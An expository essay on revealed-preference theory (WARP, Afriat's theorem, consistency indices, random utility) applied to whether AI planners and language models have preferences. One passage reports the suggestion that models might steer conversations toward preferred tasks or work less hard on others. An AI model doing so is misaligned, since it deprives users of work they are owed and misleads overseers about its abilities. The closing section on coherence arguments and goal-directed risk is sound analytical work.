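# Does consistent choice among plans show that an AI system has preferences?

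## What it would mean for a planning system to prefer one plan to another

A planning system is a program that compares possible courses of action and selects one. Route planners in cars and phones are familiar examples. Language models that pick which task to work on, or plan the steps of a job before starting it, are newer ones. Economists and philosophers have argued for most of a century about when a pattern of choices justifies saying that the chooser prefers one thing to another. Researchers now ask the same question about AI systems, often using methods from economics.

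Suppose a route planner has three plans for getting a driver across a city. Plan A takes 30 minutes and has a toll of 5. Plan B takes 38 minutes and plan C takes 45, both without a toll. The planner adds the minutes to twice the toll and picks the plan with the lowest total. The totals are 40 for A, 38 for B and 45 for C, so the planner always picks B when all three roads are open. If roadworks close B, it always picks A, and it picks C only when A and B are both closed.

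Drivers commonly say that a satnav prefers one route to another. Whether this is literally true depends on what "prefer" means, which the vocabulary of choice theory can partly clarify.

### The terms, worked on the example

A *plan* is a course of action that a system can output or carry out, in this case a route. A *menu* is the set of plans available at one moment of choice. Three routes make seven menus: all three together, the three pairs, and the three single routes, which leave nothing to decide. A *choice function* is a rule that gives, for every menu, the option or options the chooser takes from it. The planner takes B from every menu that includes it, and takes A from {A, C}. The rule covers menus that may never come up. If B never closes, nobody will see the planner choose from {A, C}, but its program already determines that it would take A.

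A *preference relation* is a ranking of options, written x ≽ y and read "x is at least as good as y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives one from a choice function by counting x as at least as good as y if the chooser takes x from some menu that also contains y. The planner's choice of B from the menu of three then gives B ≽ A and B ≽ C, and its choice of A from {A, C} gives A ≽ C. No choice supports the reverse of any of these, so the ranking is strict, with B above A and A above C.

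Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, call a choice function *rationalizable* if a single preference relation ranks the chosen option highest on every menu. The planner's choice function is rationalizable. A program that took A from {A, B, C} but B from {A, B} would not have a rationalizable choice function, because the first choice puts A above B and the second puts B above A. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) rules out such reversals.

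A *utility function* assigns numbers to the options, with higher numbers for preferred options. The planner gives better plans lower scores, so putting a minus sign before each score produces a utility function, with −38 for B, −40 for A and −45 for C. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would work equally well, as would 1000, 7 and 0, because any numbers in the same order represent the same ranking. Economists call such a utility function ordinal. The planner's choices don't reflect the sizes of the gaps between scores, which are 2 between B and A and 5 between A and C.

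An observer who sees only which of the three routes the planner picks cannot work out the exact weight it gives the toll. If *w* is the number of minutes the program counts for each unit of toll, plan A scores 30 + 5*w*. A loses to B when *w* is above 1.6 and beats C when *w* is below 3, so weights of 1.7, 2 and 2.9 all lead to the same choice.

A preference relation can represent an ordering that has nothing to do with liking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preferences in the ordinary sense of comparative likings from the use of a preference relation to express degrees of any property with the right structure, such as height. A ranking of the world's mountains by height involves no liking, but it is complete (every pair is comparable) and transitive (if one mountain is at least as tall as a second and the second as a third, the first is at least as tall as the third).

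### Three things "preference" can mean

Someone who says that the planner prefers B may mean that it has a *disposition* to choose B. A disposition is a fact about what a system would do in circumstances that may or may not arise. Salt in a dry jar, for example, is soluble because it would dissolve in water. The philosopher Francesco Guala, in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on the chooser's beliefs and that different mechanisms can produce. His example is a man who got sick from a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since, once from a gut feeling, once after thinking it over, and once from habit. The mechanism differs each time, but it is still correct to say that he has a preference against pepperoni pizza.

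The planner is also disposed to choose differently when costs change. If the toll drops from 5 to 3, A scores 36 and the planner switches to A. At a toll of exactly 4, A ties with the route the planner currently chooses. Guala holds that mice and crabs genuinely have preferences because experimenters can vary costs and benefits, find the animals' points of indifference, and watch their behaviour change systematically. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for example, are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. The route planner also does well on this test, which may be a problem for anyone who expected the test to pick out creatures with minds.

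Much recent work on AI uses "preference" in the dispositional sense. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The researchers define preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, which lets them leave aside whether the models are conscious or feel pleasure.

"Preference" can also mean *a ranking that an observer fits to the choices*. Hausman (2012) criticises this view, which he describes as the view that preferences are the ranking implicit in what people choose. Such a ranking is a summary of choices, and systems with quite different dispositions can share it. Suppose another planner uses only a stored list of routes, in the order B, A, C, and takes the first one that is open. It makes the same choices as the planner with the formula on all seven menus, so one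 ranking fits both. But if the toll is cut to 3, the formula selects A, while the list still selects B.

Finally, the word can mean *a state inside the system that explains its choices*. Rubinstein and Salant distinguish a person's behavioural preferences (the ranking that fits their choices) from their mental preferences (their actual attitude to the options), and give cases in which the two differ. In one case, someone receives two job candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and takes the top one. An observer concludes that this person favours that candidate, but the person ignored what was in the files and just likes the top of the pile. In another, a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb leads a person to consistently make the choices that minimise their own happiness. Those choices are rationalizable, but the ranking that fits them is the exact opposite of what the person wants.

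The route planner stores a weight of 2, computes a sum and compares totals, and an engineer who opened the program could point to these as the reason it picks B. If any inner state that explains a choice is a preference, then the planner has one. Many philosophers require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, and they deny that machines, plants and institutions have them, even where the behaviour looks just like choice according to a ranking. Rubinstein and Salant make a related point about a robot that takes in a menu and outputs an option. Calling its behaviour rationalizable would have no mental meaning and would mean only that its choices do not depend on procedure, for instance on whether it faces three options at once or in two stages.

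Economists sought to do without inner states because they distrusted one in particular, the pleasure, or utility, that people get from what they buy. They had used utility to explain purchases until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way of measuring pleasure and that the order in which a person ranks the options would have to do. In 1938 Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, went further in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. He argued that utility, once discredited as a psychological concept, could explain behaviour only in a circle: she bought tea because tea had more utility for her, and the evidence for the utility is that she bought tea. The newer theory had a similar problem, since an economist who cannot know utility by introspection cannot know by introspection how people would trade one good against another either. So he proposed to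 start from choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and to rest the theory of demand on the single restriction that a person who selects one batch of goods over a second does not at the same time select the second over the first. Samuelson was less committed to behaviourism than is popularly thought. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. The phrase "revealed preference" does not appear in the 1938 article, and Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, shows that it came to cover several sharply different theories.

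It is easy to explain an AI system's choices with the circular reasoning that bothered Samuelson. Someone might say that a model picked a coding task because it prefers coding tasks, and then cite that same choice as evidence of the preference. Treating the preference as a disposition partly avoids this problem, because anyone who attributes a disposition to the model is also predicting what it would choose in cases nobody has tried yet. Identifying an inner state independently of the model's choices would be another way to avoid it.

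### Four claims, and what hangs on them

"The planner prefers B" runs together four claims that are worth keeping apart:

- The system's choices are consistent.
- A ranking represents those choices.
- The system is goal-directed, in the sense that its being aimed at some outcome goes a good way towards explaining its behaviour.
- The system has preferences of its own.

Each step from one claim to the next needs a justification. To show that the route planner's choices are consistent, we go through seven menus and find no reversals. The step from consistency to a ranking is mathematical, since economists have proved under which conditions consistent choices guarantee a ranking.

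No theorem shows that a system with a ranking has a goal. The planner with the stored list has just as good a ranking as the planner with the formula, yet it is hard to name an outcome it is aimed at. If the toll were abolished, it would still send drivers down B, which would be eight minutes slower than A and no cheaper. The planner with the formula would rank A above B, as one would expect of a system aimed at quick, cheap journeys. That is some evidence of a goal, and it comes from varying the circumstances, since more choices from the same seven menus would not have supplied it.

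Even a goal may belong to someone else. Suppose a motoring club employs a clerk to answer the same queries by hand, using the same formula. The clerk's answers match the planner's at every toll, but on a day off the clerk drives C for the view of the river. The ranking that fits the clerk's answers is the club's, and not necessarily the clerk's own. Someone also set the planner's weight of 2, either an engineer who chose it or a driver who ticked a box marked "avoid tolls". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a *subjective* evaluation that belongs to an agent, and where a program only displays routes for a person to take or leave, that agent may well be the person. The clerk's choices on a day off can show that the clerk's preferences differ from the club's, but it is not obvious what could show such a difference for a program.

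How much of this has to be settled depends on why one is asking. For prediction, a stable disposition is enough. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, note that language models increasingly settle real trade-offs over resources on other people's behalf, while the models' own economic preferences remain unobserved. A firm that lets a model manage a portfolio needs to know how much risk the model will take, whatever lies behind its choices. Wang and colleagues add that models might steer conversations towards tasks they prefer, or work less hard on others. Judging how dangerous a model is takes more, because a fitted ranking can mislead in situations nobody has tested, as it would have done with the two planners once the toll changed. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the danger a language model poses depends on its propensities, including any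 goals and values that emerge in it, as well as on its capabilities.

The hardest question is whether preferences give a system interests. On one standard view of welfare, people are better off the more their desires are satisfied. If that view extends to machines, a system with preferences of its own can be made better or worse off. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) therefore begins with the question of whether artificial systems have mental states such as beliefs and desires. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites an argument by Ladak that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may give an AI system moral standing even if it isn't conscious. But dispositions to choose some plans over others don't seem enough to give a system interests. If they were, a route planner would be slightly worse off whenever roadworks closed the route it would otherwise choose, and hardly anyone believes that. In *Probing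 the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung compare the preferences models report with where they go in a virtual environment, and treat preference satisfaction as a possible measure of welfare. They concede that on more demanding conceptions of preference, which may require consciousness or a particular internal structure, their results are not strong evidence that the models have preferences at all.

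## The axioms of consistent choice and the ranking they guarantee

Write c(S) for what the planner takes from menu S. On the four menus that leave it something to decide, its choices at a toll of 5 are:

c({A, B, C}) = {B}, c({A, B}) = {B}, c({B, C}) = {B}, c({A, C}) = {A}

The right-hand sides are sets, to allow ties. These four choices are enough to check the axioms that economists use to define consistency, and to derive the ranking B, A, C.

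### Alpha, beta and the weak axiom

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the name *property alpha* to a condition on menus that shrink. A chooser that takes x from a menu must also take x from any smaller menu that still contains it:

if x ∈ S ⊆ T and x ∈ c(T), then x ∈ c(S)

The planner takes B from {A, B, C}, so alpha requires it to take B from {A, B} and {B, C}, and it does. Alpha doesn't constrain the choice from {A, C}, because that menu doesn't include B.

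A chooser can violate alpha and still have a coherent ranking. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson 2005) models what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Suppose four options are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to a chooser who sees the differences between them less clearly on longer menus and sets a lower threshold there. From all four, the chooser accepts the options worth 1, 2 and 3. Without the option worth 0, the chooser accepts only the one worth 3. This violates alpha because the chooser now rejects the options worth 1 and 2, which were acceptable on the larger menu, even though their values haven't changed.

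*Property beta* is about ties on menus that grow. If a chooser takes both x and y from a menu, then on any larger menu it must take both or neither:

if x, y ∈ c(S), S ⊆ T and y ∈ c(T), then x ∈ c(T)

At a toll of 5, the planner never returns two routes, so it satisfies beta trivially. At a toll of 4, A and B tie, and a planner that reports ties returns both from {A, B}. Beta then requires it to return both from {A, B, C} as well, so returning only B would violate beta.

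The weak axiom, WARP, does the work of both properties. If the chooser takes x when y is available, it never takes y from a menu containing x without taking x as well:

if x, y ∈ S ∩ T, x ∈ c(S) and y ∈ c(T), then x ∈ c(T)

The planner takes B when A and C are available, so it must not take A or C alone from any menu that includes B. It takes A only from {A, C} and never takes C from a menu that includes A, so it passes.

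If the observer has seen choices from every pair of options, alpha and beta together are equivalent to WARP. To derive WARP from them, suppose the chooser takes x from S and y from T, and both menus contain both options. By alpha, it takes both from {x, y}. Since it takes y from T, it also takes x from T, by beta.

Ties are a problem in practice because, as Dean (2015) notes in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, an observer sees only the one option someone picked, never the full set of equally good options. If the chooser may be indifferent between all options, any pattern of picks fits a ranking. The usual solution is to assume that there are no ties. Beta then holds automatically, and alpha alone guarantees a ranking if every menu is observed.

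### From the weak axiom to a ranking

By the central theorem, choices satisfy WARP exactly when there is a complete and transitive ranking whose top option or options are what the chooser takes from each menu. The theorem assumes that the chooser always takes something and that an observer has seen the choices from every menu of two or three options. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) credits the theorem to Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Sen (1971). Arrow had assumed that the observer sees the choices from every finite menu. According to *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009), Sen recognized that pairs and triples are enough. Twenty options make 1,048,575 menus, of which only 1,330 are pairs or triples.

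The proof defines the ranking using choices from pairs. Let x ≽ y mean that the chooser takes x from {x, y}, possibly along with y. This ranking is complete because the chooser takes at least one option from every pair.

To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}. If the chooser takes z, WARP requires it to take y as well, because it took y from {y, z}. If it takes y, WARP requires it to take x as well, because it took x from {x, y}. It must take something, so it takes x. Because it took x when z was available, WARP does not allow it to take z alone from {x, z}, so x ≽ z.

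The ranking must also reproduce the choices. If the chooser takes x from a menu S, then by WARP it cannot take only y from {x, y} for any other y in S, so x ranks at least as high as everything in S. Conversely, suppose x ranks at least as high as everything in S, and the chooser takes y from S. It took x from {x, y}, so by WARP it also takes x from S. For the other direction of the theorem, suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y is at the top of a menu containing x. Then by transitivity x is also at the top, as WARP requires.

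If the set of options is finite, we can turn the ranking into a utility function by assigning each option the number of options, including itself, that rank no higher than it does.

Schenone separates two things that WARP guarantees, a transitive ranking and a match between that ranking and the choices. Either can hold without the other. In one of his examples, a shopper takes apples over any other single fruit, is indifferent between bananas and kiwis, and takes either of those over dates. These pairwise choices give a transitive ranking with dates at the bottom, yet from all four fruits the shopper takes apples and dates. In another example, a traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels but is indifferent between Korea and either city, and from all three takes Amsterdam and Korea. No choice goes against the pairwise comparisons, but they don't form a transitive ranking because indifference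 is not transitive. The fruit example matters for forced-choice tests of language models, because a model's choices between pairs could be transitive while its choices from longer lists don't match the resulting ranking.

### What goes wrong when menus are missing

Suppose another planner's log covers only the three pairs, and the planner took B from {A, B}, A from {A, C} and C from {B, C}. These choices satisfy alpha, beta and WARP, because a violation requires two menus that share at least two routes, and these menus share only one. But no ranking fits the choices, since it would have to put B above A, A above C and C above B. If the log had also covered the menu of all three routes, the choices would have violated alpha and WARP whatever the planner took from it, because each route loses to another in some pair.

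Tyson quotes the philosopher Hans Herzberger, who called this sort of thing "gerrymandered satisfaction" of the requirements of rationality, where the data have gaps exactly where an inconsistency would have appeared.

Marcel Richter's *congruence axiom* deals with missing menus by following chains of comparisons. Taking x when y is available directly reveals x as good as y, and a chain of such comparisons from x to y reveals it indirectly. The axiom reads:

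if y ∈ c(S), x ∈ S, and x is directly or indirectly revealed as good as y, then x ∈ c(S)

In the log, B is directly revealed as good as A, and A as good as C, so B is indirectly revealed as good as C. Congruence therefore requires the planner to take B as well when it takes C from {B, C}. It took only C, so the log violates congruence. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border 2012) gives Richter's result that, for any collection of menus, a chooser who takes something from every observed menu has a complete and transitive ranking behind its choices exactly when it satisfies congruence. The ranking formed by chains of direct comparisons is transitive by construction but may leave some options uncompared. A theorem Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 allows the missing comparisons to be filled in without overturning any strict one.

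More than one ranking often fits the choices in a log. If a log contains only the choice of B from {A, B, C}, then B ranks first, but A could rank above or below C.

### Purchases, and Afriat's theorem

Observers of consumers never see choices from every pair and triple of options. Someone with 10 to spend chooses from an infinite menu, all the combinations of goods that cost 10 or less, and the data cover only a few such menus. But prices provide information that a bare list of options does not.

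Let p·x be the cost of a bundle x at prices p, and let xₜ be the bundle a consumer bought at prices pₜ. Economists call xₜ revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning the consumer could have afforded xₛ when buying xₜ, and strictly revealed preferred if xₛ would have cost less. Samuelson suspected, correctly for three or more goods, that his ban on reversals between two bundles was too weak to guarantee a utility function. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker supplied the missing condition, now called the *strong axiom of revealed preference* (SARP), which extends the ban to cycles of any length.

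SARP rules out ties, because it treats every affordable bundle the consumer passed over as worse than the one bought. The *generalized axiom* (GARP) allows ties by permitting a cycle of revealed preference as long as no comparison in it is strict.

For the strict comparisons, economists assume *local non-satiation*, which means that close to any bundle there is another that the consumer likes better. Without some such assumption, no data could refute the claim that a consumer's choices follow a preference ranking, since a consumer who was indifferent between all bundles could have bought any of them. With it, a consumer who could have bought xₛ and had money left over could also have afforded a nearby bundle they like better than xₛ, so they must prefer the bundle they did buy to xₛ.

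Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP captures everything this hypothesis implies for a finite set of purchases. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state the theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, the following are equivalent:

- Some locally non-satiated preference relation rationalizes the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all pairs of purchases s and t.
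- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

In the inequalities, uₜ is the utility of bundle t and λₜ is the utility of an extra unit of money when the consumer bought that bundle. The utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by at most λₜ times the extra cost of s at t's prices. If s would have been cheaper than t at those prices, its utility must be lower. If the numbers satisfy all the inequalities, the function U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)] is a utility function of the kind in the last line. Linear programming can quickly find such numbers or show that none exist.

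*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example of two inconsistent purchases. The version here multiplies the original quantities by ten and calls the two goods tea and coffee. In week 1, tea costs 0.50 and coffee costs 1, and the consumer spends 10 on 4 teas and 8 coffees. In week 2, the prices are swapped, and the consumer spends 10 on 10 teas. The 10 teas would have cost only 5 in week 1, so the first bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the second. But the first bundle would have cost only 8 in week 2, so the second is also strictly revealed preferred to the first. Afriat's inequalities give u₂ ≤ u₁ − 5λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

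### Scoring partial consistency

Real choosers rarely pass such tests perfectly, so researchers score how close they come. When the data are choices between pairs, they can count the triples of options that form a cycle. For purchases, the standard score is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, which measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. For a number e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ. The index is the supremum of the values of e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. In the tea and coffee example, the week 2 comparison holds only if 8 ≤ 10e. When e falls below 0.8, the comparison fails and the cycle disappears, so the index is 0.8.

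Many empirical papers would describe this consumer as wasting 20% of her income. Echenique objects that she wasted money only if she could have achieved some objective for less, and that objective can't be utility, because no utility function fits her choices. If her objective is to get the same two bundles, she could have bought each in the other week for 13 in total instead of 20, a saving of 35%. He recommends the more careful interpretation in Polisson and Quah's *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index* (2024). There, an index of 0.8 means roughly that, under some utility function, no bundle costing less than 80% of what she spent on a purchase would have been better than the one she bought.

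The index can also hide large differences between choosers. Echenique imagines Alice, who shops by one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten and by a very different set in the tenth, and Bob, who alternates between the same two sets. Both score 0.8. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) compares five scores, including the Houtman-Maks index, which counts how many purchases one must discard before the rest satisfy GARP. The count is one for Alice and five for Bob.

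Even a score of 1 does not guarantee that choices satisfy GARP. If one comparison in a cycle holds with exact equality, shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the cycle, so the index equals 1 even though GARP fails. Murphy and Banerjee (2015) found that such cases made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes scoring language models on invented shopping problems and penalising them in training for scores below 1. He shows that drawing the prices at random from a continuous distribution avoids the problem with probability one, provided that the model spends its whole budget and answers each problem independently of the others.

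### Choosers that vary from one occasion to the next

A language model that samples its answers may pick B today and A tomorrow from the same menu. Under deterministic axioms, this is either a tie or an inconsistency. *Random utility models* instead assume that each option x has a fixed value v(x), and that on each occasion the chooser adds a random disturbance to each value and picks the option with the highest sum. The order of two options therefore reverses often when their values are close and rarely when they are far apart.

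The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed disturbances. In the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability of taking x over y is

P(x over y) = e^v(x) / (e^v(x) + e^v(y))

The logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed to study how commuters travel, extends the formula to longer menus by dividing e^v(x) by the sum of e^v(y) over every option y on the menu.

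A noisy version of the route planner might have values equal to the old scores divided by five: −7.6 for B, −8 for A and −9 for C. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it chooses B over A 60% of the time, A over C 73% and B over C 80%. If an observer sees one choice from each pair, there is a 17% chance that the three choices form a cycle, even though the values stay fixed. Repeated choices are therefore much more informative about such a chooser than single ones. They also show that the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between B and A, which the original planner's choices do not show.

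Its size depends on the assumed shape of the disturbances. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the values and all the disturbances leaves every probability the same.

These models can misdescribe a chooser, and fitting one does not test it. Suppose a system takes B over A, A over C and C over B, each 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit will still give every route a value, but all three values will be the same and the prediction for every pair will be 50%, so the failure shows only when the predictions are compared with the data. The model also implies that odds multiply along a chain. The noisy planner's odds of 1.5 for B over A and 2.7 for A over C give about 4 for B over C, which is the 80% above. For longer menus, every random utility model implies that opening another route never makes the planner more likely to take one that was already open, which is a probabilistic condition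 similar to alpha. Dziewulski and colleagues' survey lists several tests of random utility on budget data.

### How much of the ranking the choices settle

When an observer has seen the choices from all the pairs and triples, and they satisfy WARP, only one ranking fits, though the utility function is still only ordinal. Purchases may leave the ranking itself largely undetermined. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, warn against reading too much into the function that Afriat's inequalities produce. Suppose the consumer had bought 16 teas and 2 coffees in week 1, and 2 teas and 16 coffees in week 2. Each bundle costs 10 at its own week's prices and 17 at the other's, so the consumer could not afford either bundle in the week they bought the other. The purchases satisfy GARP, and one can choose the numbers in the inequalities to rank either bundle higher.

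Two different rankings can fit even complete data on purchases. Border describes a consumer who always wants more of the first good and uses the second only to break ties. At any positive prices, this consumer spends everything on the first good, and so does someone who wants only the first good, so they buy the same things on every possible budget. But if the first good is tea and the second is coffee, and each is offered 5 teas alone or 5 teas with a coffee, the consumer who breaks ties would take the coffee and the other would be indifferent.

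The theorems do not limit what the ranking may favour. Border gives the example of a person with a great fear of odd numbers, who takes $2 over $1,001 and $1,001 over $1, and who is rational by the technical definition. Likewise, Andrews says that coherence does not restrict which objective rationalizes a language model's behaviour. The proofs also assume nothing about how the chooser arrives at its choices, whether by a formula or from a stored list. Border puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies that people have preferences and act on them, but he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the mental processes by which people choose do not require the notion of preference.

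## How much a passed consistency test rules out

A planner that always takes the open road whose name comes first in the alphabet satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), and so does a planner that minimises travel time. A planner that tosses coins will violate it sooner or later. Passing a consistency test is therefore good evidence that a system isn't choosing at random, but no evidence that it isn't following an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order.

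### Passing by luck

Suppose a system chooses from every pair of n options by tossing a fair coin. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) equally likely patterns of choice. Each strict ranking of the options produces exactly one transitive pattern, and there are n! rankings, so the choices come out transitive with probability

n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

A system that picks at random from every pair of three options has a 6 in 8 chance, or 0.75, of making choices that fit a ranking. The chance is about 0.12 for five options and about one in ten million for ten. Testing larger menus as well lowers it further. If the system also picks at random from all three options, only 6 of the 24 possible sets of choices fit a ranking, so the chance of passing falls from 0.75 to 0.25. With four options and every menu, the chance is 24 in 20,736.

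Passing a consistency test favors one explanation over another only to the extent that the first made a pass more likely. A system with a fixed ranking always passes, so a pass on three pairs multiplies the odds of a fixed ranking over coin tosses by only 1.3. A pass on all ten pairs of five options multiplies them by about 8.5. Many real choosers are neither perfectly steady nor random. The noisy route planner avoids a cycle 83% of the time, so a pass on three pairs does little to distinguish it from a system that chooses by coin toss or from a planner that never wavers.

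In tests on purchases, the chance of passing depends on the prices. The economist Gary Becker, in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), imagined impulsive households that pick any bundle they can afford at random. Stephen Bronars used such households as a benchmark in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987). He generated random purchases at the prices and budgets in a dataset and counted how often they violated GARP. The more often random purchases violate GARP, the more informative it is when the real consumer passes.

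The two weeks of tea and coffee do badly on this measure. Suppose a shopper with 10 to spend each week picks the share that goes on tea at random, with every share equally likely. The shopper could have afforded the week 1 bundle in week 2 only if at most a third of the week 1 money went on tea, and the week 2 bundle in week 1 only if at least two thirds of the week 2 money did. Apart from exact ties, the choices violate GARP when both conditions hold. The probability of this is one in nine, so a random shopper passes 89% of the time. If both prices had doubled in week 2, no purchases could have violated GARP, because the shopper could not have afforded the first bundle again.

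Andrews discusses the power of an earlier test of GPT-3.5, which used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. He accepts that the test was strong enough for its purpose, but expects problems with more goods to be more demanding. Researchers can also give far more of these problems to a language model than to a human subject.

Becker wanted to show that a market can look orderly when its shoppers are not. At a price of 0.50, the random shoppers buy 10 teas on average, and at a price of 1 they buy 5, so demand falls as the price rises even though none of them is ranking the options. The averages also satisfy GARP, because random shoppers spend half their money on each good on average, just as someone would who was maximising the number of teas times the number of coffees. A researcher who averages a language model's answers over many samples before testing them could be misled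 in the same way.

### Passing by some other rule

Any system that gives each option a fixed score, without ties, and takes the highest-scoring one will satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), whatever the score measures. The score could be the option's alphabetical position or the number of letters in its name. Testing more menus doesn't rule these systems out, because they satisfy WARP on any set of menus.

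Changing the thing that a suspected rule responds to helps test for that rule. If someone renames the roads, the alphabetical planner changes its choices and the planner with the formula does not. If a system always takes the first option listed, shuffling the lists makes its choices look random. But each of these changes tests for a rule that somebody has already thought of, and the system could be following a different one.

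Andrews's proposal to penalise inconsistency in training uses the fact that models with many different objectives can pass a consistency test. A developer measures how far the model's answers are from satisfying an axiom and adds that distance to the quantity that training minimises. The developer doesn't have to choose a utility function for the model or label any answer right or wrong.

Andrews applies the idea to beliefs as well as to the invented shopping problems. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities fits the laws of probability exactly when no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees a loss. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.4. If it bets accordingly, it will pay 0.70 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains and 0.40 for a ticket that returns 1 if it doesn't. It will have spent 1.10 on tickets that together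 return exactly 1, so it will lose 0.10 whatever the weather. Andrews's penalty is the largest loss per unit of stake that someone betting against the model can guarantee, which is 0.05 here.

Another penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. It is zero when a model's investments are consistent with maximising *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

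A model can bring all these penalties to zero and still be useless. For example, a model that gave rain a probability of 0.99 and no rain 0.01 every day of the year would never face a guaranteed loss. A model that spent its whole budget on whichever good came first in the alphabet would satisfy GARP. Andrews acknowledges that a coherent model's beliefs and utility function "could be terrible", and he offers the penalties as a supplement to other evaluations and training signals.

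If developers adopt the proposal to train models to be consistent, passes will become harder to interpret. A model trained this way would probably pass whether or not it had any goal, so a pass would mostly be evidence that the training worked. Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree. A pass would then show that the model plays that role consistently, but not that any preferences carry over to other roles.

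### Redescribing the options

A consistency test requires the observer to know when two menus contain the same option. A planner might pick road A when roads A, B and C are all open, but road B when C is closed. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), unless we treat each road with C open as a different option from the same road with C closed. In that case the two menus have no option in common, and the choices cannot conflict. If the description of every option includes the menu it appears on, no behaviour can violate WARP.

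Sometimes a redescription is correct. If closing C sends its traffic onto A, then A is slower when C is closed, and a planner that counts minutes should treat it differently. This explanation also predicts that the planner will avoid A when a football match causes the traffic. A redescription invented only to remove a contradiction doesn't predict anything.

Another way to accommodate choices that don't fit one ranking is to keep the options unchanged and allow several rankings. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler let the chooser use different rankings on different menus, and ask how few rankings are needed. With n options, n − 1 rankings are always enough. The proof starts with an option z that the chooser does not take from the full menu, and gives each other option x a ranking with x first and z second. If the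 chooser takes x from a menu, x's ranking explains the choice. If it takes z, the menu is not the full one, so some other option x is missing, and x's ranking places z above everything else on the menu.

Two rankings can explain any of the 24 choice functions for three routes. Saying that a planner has two modes, each with its own preferences, therefore rules out no pattern of choices among three routes. The same claim would be informative with many options, because almost all choice functions on n options need the full n − 1 rankings when n is large, as Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler show. For example, we would learn something substantial about a model if two rankings explained its choices from every menu drawn from twenty tasks.

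### A utility function for any behaviour

Redescription became important in AI safety because of an argument, associated with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". The usual illustration is the *money pump*. Suppose a system will pay a penny to swap route C for A, another to swap A for B, and another to swap B for C. After three trades it is back on route C and three pennies poorer. A very capable system would presumably notice and avoid such losses, so we should expect it to look as if it maximises expected utility. Many people then inferred that it would be pursuing a goal, which could be dangerous if the goal were even slightly wrong.

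Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that every system already looks like a maximiser of expected utility. Call a rule that gives an action for every possible history of the world a *policy*. For any policy, let h be a history and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise

Under U, a system scores 1 for each step at which it follows the policy, and any departure lowers the total, so the policy maximises U. For the system in the money pump, making all three trades scores 3, and refusing the last one scores 2. By this standard, trading in a circle and losing three pennies was its best option. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already remarked in the debate over tool AI that any set of actions fits some utility function.

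The construction is compatible with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which says that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility only if they satisfy four axioms. Most of those axioms concern choices between gambles, and an observer who watches a system produce one history instead of others, in a world without chance, sees no such choices. As Shah points out, the only requirement left is that the system's preferences be transitive, and a ranking that puts the actual history on top meets it.

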